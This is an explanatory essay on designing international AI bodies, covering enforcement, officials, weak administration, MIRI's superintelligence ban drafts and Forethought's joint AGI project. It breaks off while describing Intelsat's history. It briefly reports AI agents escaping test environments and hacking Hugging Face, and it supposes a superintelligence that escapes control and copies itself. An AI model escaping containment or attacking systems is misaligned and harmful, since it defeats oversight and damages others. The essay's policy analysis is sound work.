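# Designing International Bodies to Coordinate on AI: Enforcement, Choice of Officials and Resilience to Weak Administration

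## What an international AI body is and what its designers must solve

An international AI body is an organisation or standing arrangement through which governments agree on common rules for artificial intelligence and try to ensure that everyone follows them. Researchers and officials have proposed many such bodies. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers forty-nine proposals and defines institutions broadly to include formal organisations with a founding document (such as the World Trade Organization), small secretariats that serve a single treaty, and informal clubs of states like the G7.

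The proposals differ most in what the body would do. At the mild end it would assemble scientific evidence or host talks. Further along it would enforce limits on what states and companies may build, respond to emergencies, or run a research laboratory of its own. Design matters more as the powers grow. A panel of scientists that writes a poor report wastes some money. An agency that can shut down a data centre, or that owns the most capable AI in the world, can do serious damage if the wrong people run it, and no good at all if states ignore it. (Governments can also act without a new body, by regulating at home and counting on the effects abroad, or by stretching existing law and organisations to cover AI. The same review notes that states have lately leaned towards stretching what they already have.)

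### Why states might want a common body

Take two states, A and B. Each can hold back from building the most dangerous AI systems, or race to build them first. Suppose they value the four possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3: both avoid the worst dangers | A gets 0, B gets 4: B takes the lead, A falls behind |
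| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0: A takes the lead, B falls behind | A gets 1, B gets 1: neither leads for long, both run the danger |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it by itself, because each state has the same reason to break the promise as it had to race.

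Changing the payoffs does help. Suppose a common body catches a racing state with probability *p* and then imposes a loss of *F*. Racing brings an extra 1 in either column of the table, so a state does better on average by holding back once *p* × *F* exceeds 1. The loss must exceed 2 if the chance of detection is one in two, and 10 if it is one in ten.

It is unclear whether leaders see the race this way, and the answer greatly affects what an international body would need to do. If both states came to believe that superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks) would escape the control of whoever built it first, racing alone might be worth 2 to each of them instead of 4. Each would then do best to hold back if the other held back, but would still do best to race if the other raced. States in that position need reassurance more than threats, so a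 body that only reported honestly on what each side was doing might be enough.

Public statements don't show which payoff table the players have in mind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down until safety work and outside oversight could catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea but didn't help fill in the details. A competitor could endorse a slowdown under either table, since it gives up very little by endorsing one that binds everybody.

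### The parts of an international organisation

Most international organisations have the same basic structure. States sign a treaty, and all those that join it meet periodically as a conference of the parties. Between meetings, a council of a smaller group of member states supervises the secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general or secretary-general. Members fund the organisation through a common budget. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, has this structure, and many AI proposals borrow from it. The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, opened for signature in 1956.

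The IAEA's conference of the parties is called the General Conference. Each of the IAEA's members, now 180, has one vote. The Conference admits new members, elects most of the council, approves the budget and approves the choice of director general. These powers are limited. For example, it can send a budget back with recommendations but cannot rewrite it.

The IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors holds executive power. The General Conference elects 22 of its members from across the regions for two-year terms, and filled eleven of those seats in September 2025 (IAEA 2025). The outgoing Board appoints the rest for one year, choosing the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology and the most advanced state in any region those ten leave out. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, and no state has a veto. An AI body designed this way would in practice give the United States and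 China permanent seats but let other members outvote them, which both would probably dislike. IAEA members have argued over seats from the start. Noah Mayhew traces the dispute to 1955 in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, and twelve members still cannot sit on the Board because they belong to no regional group.

The Board appoints the director general for four years, subject to the Conference's approval. The director general hires the staff and is under the Board's control. No government may instruct the director general or the staff, and every member promises not to try.

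The budget follows a similar process. The director general drafts it, the Board proposes it and the Conference approves it, with a two-thirds majority required at both votes. The IAEA put its regular operating budget for 2025 at €435.8 million. Members pay by a fixed scale, but some pay late, and in 2023 late payments left the Agency shorter of cash than it had ever been. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years' contributions. Until then, a government that dislikes what the inspectors are doing can restrict their funding by paying late.

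### Verification and enforcement

Verification means finding out whether a party is meeting its obligations. Enforcement means stopping, reversing or penalising a violation once it has been found. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" often conflate the two, but the IAEA is far better equipped for verification than for enforcement.

Under the Statute, inspectors may go anywhere at any time, see any data and talk to any person, as needed to account for the nuclear material under safeguards. This right covers only projects the Agency supports and arrangements for which states have requested inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later obliged states without nuclear weapons to request it. An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board decides whether a violation has occurred. If it has, the Board calls on the state to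 correct it and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote. The Agency has no other penalties of its own, and a state that doesn't need its help loses little from these. Heavier penalties must come from governments, acting either alone or through the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. The Board referred Iran's case to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years, according to Financial News' *IAEA Board Refers Iran to UNSC for the First Time* (2026).

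In the two-state game, inspectors raise *p*, the probability of detection, while *F*, the penalty, depends mostly on people outside the Agency. Deterrence depends on the product of the two, so there is none if detection is perfect but has no consequence, or if the penalty is severe but nobody can ever impose it.

### From citizens to inspectors

A principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when their interests differ from yours and you cannot see everything they do. An international body has a chain of these problems. Citizens rely on their government, governments send delegates to the council, the council picks the director-general, and the director-general hires the inspectors who visit data centres. Orders pass down this chain and information passes up it, and at every step the person below knows more about the work than the person above.

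An international AI body can fail at any level. An inspector may not understand what the servers are doing, may take a bribe to overlook it, or may be hoping for a job at the company. The state under inspection may also have a say in who inspects it, since the IAEA designates inspectors only after consulting that state. A director-general may hire friends, hire by nationality (the IAEA Statute puts competence first but also asks for a wide geographical spread), or soften a finding to keep a powerful member friendly. Delegates to the council take orders from their governments, which may trade a vote on a violation for something they want more. Delegates may also fail to attend. The IAEA Board needs two-thirds of its members present, so twelve absences can stop a meeting.

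Governments may give more weight to the AI companies they host than to their voters. Voters are also so far removed from inspections that they can hardly tell whether a year had no violations or nobody checked for them.

An operator is any person or office that runs an agreement day to day, from the director-general to an inspector or a council delegate. Weak administration is management by operators who are incompetent, corrupt, captured, absent or unable to agree. An official is captured when they have come under the control of the people they are supposed to oversee or of a single member state.

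After an inspector spots a violation, enforcement still depends on four steps: the inspector reports it, the director-general forwards it, the council votes to act, and governments carry out the decision. If each step independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, all four succeed about 66 percent of the time. If each succeeds 70 percent of the time, the figure drops to 24 percent. With an even chance of detection, the loss needed to deter a state in the game above rises from 2 to about 3 in the first case and to more than 8 in the second. Real cheats would probably do better than these averages suggest, because they can find the weakest person in the chain and pressure them.

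Designers of an AI body therefore have to find a way to make states comply when breaking the rules would benefit them, including states strong enough to withstand most penalties. They have to decide who appoints the body's officials, who pays them and who can dismiss them. And because any method of selection will sometimes produce incompetent or dishonest officials, they have to plan for weak administration and work out which parts of the agreement would still function under it.

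The solutions conflict with one another. Stronger penalties increase the incentive to capture the office that controls them. Extra votes and appeals slow down a good director-general as much as they restrain a bad one.

Designers can make a body depend less on its operators by using bright-line rules, whose breach anyone can establish with little judgment. The opposite is discretion, the freedom of an official to decide case by case. Several AI proposals use a bright-line limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Designers can also choose the default outcome, which is what happens under the rules if the responsible body takes no decision. Under the IAEA Statute, a member's offer of nuclear material to the Agency runs for the next calendar year unless the Board decides otherwise, so the offer stands even if the Board is paralysed. Penalties,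 however, require a Board decision. The director general must pass an inspector's report of a violation to the Board, but if the Board cannot reach a decision, the violator faces no penalty from the Agency.

### What is particular to AI

An international AI body must deal with a technology that keeps changing. The IAEA Statute could define its subject by listing isotopes such as plutonium-239, which are the same today as in 1956. But a compute limit that covers every dangerous AI system this year may miss some next year, as developers learn to get the same ability out of fewer operations. Treaties adjust slowly. An amendment to the IAEA Statute needs a two-thirds vote of the Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. The UN's new AI bodies won't be reviewed until 2027 or 2028, Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker.

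Very few states and companies matter in frontier AI development. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same reporter that "the brakes" are in the hands of a few companies and the governments that host them. Any negotiation would therefore involve few parties, but one of them can wreck the agreement by withdrawing. This concentration also means that most of the people who understand the technology well enough to inspect it work for the companies being inspected.

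Only a few firms can design or make the best AI chips, and training a leading model takes huge numbers of them, so a treaty body might count chips roughly as the IAEA accounts for uranium. At present the United States uses this concentrated supply for its own ends. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, the second-tier AI chip of the American firm Nvidia, was still the best that China could buy under licence. The US Commerce Department had also just moved to restrict Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. If China catches up, a treaty that relies on counting chips will need Chinese factories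 to let inspectors see their production records.

Irreversible harm is another problem, because it upsets the usual logic of treaties. When two states play the game above every year, the cheated side can respond by racing too, and that threat alone may hold both back. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later year, while a state that complies gets 3 every year. Complying is the better choice as long as each year counts for at least a third as much as the year before. This no longer holds if the first breach settles the contest, because a state that expects a short head start to become a permanent lead has no reason to fear retaliation in later years.

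Accidents raise the same difficulty. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). If a much more capable system escaped and copied itself widely, a finding of non-compliance six months later would come too late to help much.

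### The position in December 2026

Several forums now deal with AI, but none can inspect or penalise the United States or China. The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance gather evidence and host discussion. The Security Council held its first meeting on safety risks from advanced AI in September 2026, but it cannot impose sanctions over an American or Chinese veto. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen AI bodies and instruments on whether they had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO, a Chinese proposal, had one of the five in June. Only the European Union's AI Act had them all, and it binds companies that do business in Europe, not the American or Chinese governments. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to open a dialogue and a channel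 for reporting AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. By mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, but did not explain how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same Shenzhen gathering, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

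There are four main positions on going further. Advocates of a ban want states to prohibit the most dangerous AI outright, under rules simple enough for ordinary officials to apply. Supporters of a joint project want the leading states to build advanced AI together in one place, under shared control. Others want a treaty organisation open to every state, with permanent bodies that write and update the rules. Those who distrust all international bodies would leave authority with national governments, which already have courts, police and regulators, and let them coordinate only where they choose to.

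## The case for a ban that ordinary officials could run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, wants governments to stop anyone from building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A milder plan would ban development everywhere except in one international laboratory, which would proceed with care. They reject this plan in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online supplement to the book, mainly because they think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. They compare the laboratory to a team of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold even if they cooperate well.

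They also doubt that the laboratory would have the right person in charge.

### The head of an international laboratory

The laboratory's head would have to reject every one of thousands of proposals, probably for decades, while gifted researchers promised a cure for cancer and vast wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the job would go to someone who sees approving research as part of it, or who would be embarrassed to keep refusing bright, eager people. The laboratory would then keep building smarter systems until one killed everybody.

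Some arithmetic shows how reliable the head would need to be. Suppose 1,000 of the proposals would end in disaster, and the head rejects each of these with a probability of 99.9 percent. The chance of rejecting all of them is about 37 percent. With 3,000 such proposals it is 5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of getting through the first 1,000, the head could afford to be wrong only about once in 10,000 times. (This treats each decision as independent. A head with a firm rule would do better, and one who gave way under mounting pressure would do worse.)

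The argument works only if dangerous proposals are hard to tell from safe ones, since otherwise the head could rely on tests, and if a single wrong approval is irreversible. The head must also lose something by refusing that they wouldn't lose by approving, and governments must be unable or unwilling to appoint someone who would accept that loss. The claims about testing and irreversibility come from MIRI's view of the technology, and anyone who expects weaker systems to give clear warnings will reject them. The claims about the head and the governments concern institutions, where Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are less confident.

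Yudkowsky and Soares draw their evidence on institutions from two disasters in 1986. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test after three failed attempts in earlier years, and expected to lose their jobs if they didn't complete it. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after postponing it three times in quick succession. Both cases suggest that the pressure to proceed grows with each delay. But Yudkowsky and Soares picked them because they ended badly, and didn't count the occasions when managers called off a test or a launch for the fourth time, so the two cases can't show how often a typical head would give in to that pressure.

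### What a ban leaves to officials

Officials enforcing a ban check whether anyone has broken it, which is closer to ordinary inspection work. MIRI's technical governance team drafted such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team cites as precedents American slaughterhouses, which can't operate without a government inspector on site, and American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident inspectors. Nobody expects these inspectors to be exceptional people. If the limits are low enough, an inspector who wrongly approves a small training run also does much less damage than a laboratory head who wrongly approves a huge one.

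Setting those limits takes an educated guess, though. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI explains that it chose low limits because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous system needs. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Inspectors can still apply a compute limit as a bright-line rule.

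Exemptions bring back the problem of the laboratory head on a smaller scale. MIRI's two draft agreements, one published with the book and one in the paper, both let officials exempt activities that the director-general deems safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Exempted training runs may exceed the upper limit. The director-general would therefore hear the same promises of medical breakthroughs that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to sway the head of a laboratory. However, the book's draft requires a two-thirds vote of the council for an exemption, and the paper's draft lets any council member veto one.

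The ban on research, which is meant to stop algorithms from improving while compute is capped, requires even more judgment. *Article VIII* of the book's draft restricts any improvement in methods that would make the most advanced models more capable or more efficient. Scher and colleagues restrict only improvements that would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute needed. Their wording allows more harmless research, but an official has to decide what counts as significant. In both drafts, a research division sorts restricted work into "controlled" and "banned".

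Verifying the research ban would be difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Critics of a ban see this kind of monitoring as a danger in itself. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025), the paper's lead author described verification as one of the plan's weak points and warned that tracking people would be much less useful once AI systems did most of the research. AI systems have taken on a growing share of it since then.

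Two rules reduce the need for judgment. Under the paper's draft, officials keep a whitelist of approved techniques, and any training run above the lower limit may use only those. An inspector can then compare the code with the list instead of working out whether a new technique is dangerous. Both drafts also presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended.

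### Two drafts of the governing body

The book's version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the IAEA and the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Under its *Article III*, every party has one vote in a conference that sets policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the council's fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats, without a veto. The council appoints the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them.

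Scher and colleagues replaced this in November 2025 with a council of two, the United States and China, which can admit others later. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the permanent staff, called the Coalition Technical Body. The other parties have no conference where they can vote. The council must invite all parties to a review every three years, and they can suggest amendments, which the council may ignore.

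| Decision | Book's draft treaty | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Both the US and China |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | May start if the agency doesn't respond for 30 days | Needs written approval from a US and a Chinese inspector |
| Exemption from the training limits | Two-thirds of the council | Technical Body, unless a council member vetoes |
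| Amendment | Takes effect only if no party objects | Both the US and China |
| Budget | Paid by all parties | Paid by council members |

The notes to the book's draft already discuss the reasons for replacing a central agency with a narrow deal between the United States and China. A central agency requires a lot of trust, and states might suspect that its most powerful members controlled it. The two countries would each give up less autonomy under a narrow deal.

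The two councils would fail in different ways. On the fifteen-member council, eight members can order a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) of an American data centre over American objections. One captured or absent delegate changes little. But other members could outvote the United States and China, as they can on the IAEA's Board, so the two might never join. The two-member council solves that problem by letting each of them block inspections of its own territory. Even when both approve an inspection, the inspectors must be acceptable to the inspected state, and no state has to accept more than twenty inspections a year.

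To make up for this, Scher and colleagues have the two governments check on each other directly. Each uses its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the Technical Body must give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would still have its satellites, intercepts and informants, but it wouldn't see inside the building.

The newer draft, in the paper, is worse for every state except the two that could amend it. *Article XIV* of the book's draft protects small states by letting any party block an amendment. Under the paper's draft, two governments could rewrite the agreement without the consent of other members, such as France or India. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and either give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

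Both designs are still available. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, from May 2026, kept the same training limits, dual approval and two-member council, and added that the council might never grow beyond two. The book's website still had the fifteen-member version in April, and MIRI announced no revised draft in its latest blog posts in early December.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for either version is missing. They outline a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and domestic chip tracking, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs, and ends with binding limits. The incident-reporting channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 would fit the second step.

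### One training run, step by step

The paper's draft does not restrict training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and larger runs are illegal. Some developers were already using more than the upper limit in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that were above the limit in mid-2025, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

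Suppose a Japanese company wants to train a new model for drug design with 10^23 FLOP, ten times the lower limit and a tenth of the upper one. It plans to use 1,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip that the drafts take as their unit of computing power. At the speeds the paper assumes, the run would take about 28 hours. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility, so the chips are already under observation. The approval then goes as follows:

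1. Japan reports the run to the Technical Body before it starts, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. If the staff can't see enough of the data, they can refuse the run.
2. The Technical Body approves in advance a set of small changes that the company may make during training.
3. An American and a Chinese inspector come to the facility and check that the code uses only whitelisted techniques. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes.
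4. Once training begins, the Technical Body can monitor it, ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.
5. The Technical Body can test the finished model and use the results to decide whether the limits need to change.

Under the newer rule, the run doesn't start if an inspector is absent, confused or under orders to stall. Under Article IV of the book's draft, by contrast, the company could begin after 30 days without a reply, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice. The newer rule is safer for a body with weak administration, because a failure to reply never counts as approval.

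Requiring two signatures also makes corruption harder, since bribing one inspector isn't enough. If each inspector misses 20 percent of dangerous runs, and they err independently, both miss only 4 percent. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both look at the same code and the same trick could fool them. Two signatures also mean more wrongful refusals. If each inspector wrongly rejects 20 percent of harmless runs, together they stop 36 percent.

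Some refusals would have nothing to do with safety. The paper's draft sets no deadline for the inspectors and provides no specific appeal against a refusal. China could hold up the Japanese run to win a trade concession, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese hospital. Japan could raise a dispute with the council, but the state holding up its run would have a veto there. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up some benefits of AI, but a process this easy to abuse might lose the support of the states bound by it.

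The company could also cheat by using the 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, that it may legally keep outside any monitored facility. Training with 10^23 FLOP on those chips would take about 73 days, and inspectors would have no routine reason to visit. Scher and colleagues tolerate this gap because reaching the upper limit that way would take two years. The agreement depends on whistleblowers and intelligence services to detect hidden runs of medium size.

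By contrast, a state with a very large data centre of 100,000 H100s could pass the upper limit in under three hours, but it would have 24 hours to admit inspectors for a challenge inspection. Only continuous monitoring inside the building could catch such a run in time. The draft requires this at every declared cluster, through inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, but Scher and colleagues describe research on these methods as still at an early stage.

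### Changing the limits in an emergency

Both drafts let the director-general change the training limits immediately when waiting would be a security risk, so that the limits stay up to date. The same power covers the size of chip clusters that states must declare and the boundaries of restricted research. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the book's draft, the council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then decides by majority. In the paper's draft, a single veto ends the change.

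Suppose a new technique makes runs of 10^23 FLOP dangerous, and the director-general lowers the upper limit from 10^24 to 10^22. If China objects, the old limit returns after 30 days. A deadlock over the limit therefore allows more training, unlike a deadlock over a single run, which stops that run. Dual approval partly makes up for this, because an American inspector who thinks the new technique is dangerous can still refuse every run above 10^22. Emergency changes to the permitted cluster size or the research rules have no similar protection.

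Both drafts allow emergency changes that loosen limits as well as tighten them. A captured director-general could declare that holding back some defensive AI system was a security risk, and raise the limit. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, 260 times the normal upper limit. Under the paper's draft, either council member could veto the change as soon as it noticed, while the book's draft would require a majority to act. Adding a sentence that lets the director-general lower limits alone but never raise them would remove most of this danger.

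### From complaint to attack

A state that suspects a violation first notifies the suspected party, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the complaining state isn't satisfied, it can take the matter to the council and ask for a challenge inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the violator surrender AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions".

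This procedure can work against most countries, but not against the United States or China, because the council needs consensus and either country would have to vote to convict itself.

The paper therefore has a second route that bypasses the council. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence may act alone. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures, such as trade sanctions, freezing assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but an attacker that sits on the council can veto a finding against itself.

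An incompetent or bribed director-general can't obstruct this kind of enforcement, because it doesn't need the director-general's consent. But it does depend on the good judgment of whichever government has the means to attack. "Credible evidence" is not a clear-cut rule, and governments have misread intelligence about weapons programmes before. Abecassis, who co-wrote the paper, thinks of the arrangement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals. That is probably the most accurate description, since the secretariat keeps the records but the threat comes from the members' armed forces.

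Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a precedent. The United States and Israel reportedly damaged its centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010, and both bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

They nonetheless treat deterrence as central to the agreement, and want force available as a last resort to deter even governments that wrongly expect to benefit from a recklessly built superintelligence. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would mainly need reassurance that others were holding back. The governments that need deterring are those that don't believe this, and they are also the least likely to sign.

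### Lifting the ban

Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until superintelligence can be developed safely. They suggest possible conditions for lifting it: a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people intend, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They also suggest creating a globally monitored AI development project.

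That project would need a head who would refuse dangerous proposals. MIRI can reply that the job would be easier by then, since decades of research would have produced tests that an ordinary person could rely on. This is a reasonable answer if the research succeeds. But somebody would first have to certify that it had succeeded, after years of pressure to end the ban from patients, companies and armed forces. Whoever did this would be in much the same position as the head of the laboratory that Yudkowsky and Soares warn against.

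The two-member council offers some protection. Both governments must agree to end the ban formally, so one cautious government can keep the rule in place after the other has lost patience. But it can't stop the other from withdrawing. Over thirty years the United States would hold seven or eight presidential elections, and any of the winners could give twelve months' notice of withdrawal. The draft requires a departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. If the United States or China refused, the remaining members would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting it leave with its clusters intact.

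## The case for a joint project to build advanced AI

Under a ban, states would have to do without the most advanced AI for decades. Supporters of a joint project instead want the leading countries to pool their money, chips and researchers, stop rival efforts at home, and share control of whatever they build.

A joint project is meant to prevent the three risks that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes. A state that races may lose to its rival, set off a war, or build something that escapes human control. War is a danger partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments can both expect to win. A government that fears a sudden shift in power may also strike early. Countries that pooled their work would stop racing each other but might still race countries outside the project. Rendall and colleagues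 think that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so an alliance built to outpace it could start such a race.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than people can. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle the arrival of very advanced AI, calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The plan is unusually concrete, down to vote shares and a draft treaty.

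The joint project Forethought proposes would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany matter to the supply of chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later, and assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. Other countries, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could buy shares in the project.

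Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the upper limit in MIRI's drafts. A non-member that respected the same limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". It would get access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the technology to violate its sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade. In the two-state game, these terms raise the payoff for holding back and lower the payoff for racing.

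The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage, so AGI would arrive sooner. Forethought accepts this because a project far ahead of its competitors could pause for a few months at the most dangerous stage and still be ahead. It compares the plan with an American government project, regulated private companies and a UN-led project, but not with a ban. Someone who thinks that nobody can make superintelligence safe in a few months will see little value in the pause. Even if a few months would help, whether the project used its lead to slow down would depend on who held the votes.

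### Who could pass or block a decision

The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. The plan would reserve 10 percent for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Non-founders could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would get none.

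A country needs more than 1 percent of the investment for a seat on the board of governors, the project's council. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent evenly, each would have about 1.9 percent and qualify. India would probably have to buy more equity to qualify, because its portion of the reserved equity would be only about 0.9 percent if every country were in good standing.

Most decisions need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include choosing the company that develops the AI, constraining the values it trains into the system, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), punishing violations and amending the treaty.

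The table assumes that countries buy all the equity on sale, that the reserved equity carries votes, and that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares.

| In favour | Votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| US and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | Passes | Fails without another 5.3% |
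| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| US and all non-founders | 85% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except four of the smaller founders | 92.5% | 5 | Passes | Fails |

The United States could by itself approve the budget for a training run ten times larger than the last one, because neither budgets nor the start of a training run is among the major decisions. The other members, with 48 percent of the votes, could not stop the run even if they thought it too dangerous. A safety policy, which needs two-thirds of the votes, might restrict it.

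Deploying the finished model is a major decision. The United States could block it alone, and so could any four of the other founders, even with only 7.5 percent of the votes between them. The non-founders together could not, because their 33 percent is just short of a third. A deadlock would keep the model from the public, but the project would already have built it.

The allies' veto depends on a condition that is missing from the draft treaty in the same document, which requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. The United States could reach that threshold with about 14.7 percentage points from any other voters, and could overrule all eight of its fellow founders.

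The United States might not need even those votes. If unsold equity carries no votes, only 77 percent of the equity could vote on the first day, and the American 52 percent would make up 67.5 percent of that, enough to amend the treaty alone. The same would happen later if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, since their equity never votes. Writing the founders' condition into the treaty would prevent this.

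### Checks built into the hardware

Half the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the other members' votes would matter little if the US government seized the machines. Forethought therefore adds two physical checks. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would keep one part of the encrypted model weights.

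Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the plan with fuller notes, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to split control of the model weights among the founders. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret number, hide that number in the equation of a degree-five polynomial curve, and give each founder one point on the curve. Recovering the number would take any six points, since five or fewer reveal nothing about it. Six founders could therefore unlock the model together, but the United States couldn't do so alone.

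This protects a stored copy of the weights, but the chips need them decrypted to run the model, so a government that took over a working data centre could bypass the lock. The kill switches are meant to guard against this, but a leader could use one wrongly. If each of nine leaders could use a switch alone, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of doing so wrongly, the annual chance of a wrongful shutdown would be almost 9 percent. Forethought also doubts that Washington would accept the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

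### How the real Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the American government wanted a quick success in the space race. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a satellite monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to create a global satellite system with other nations. An interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia established Intelsat in 1964.

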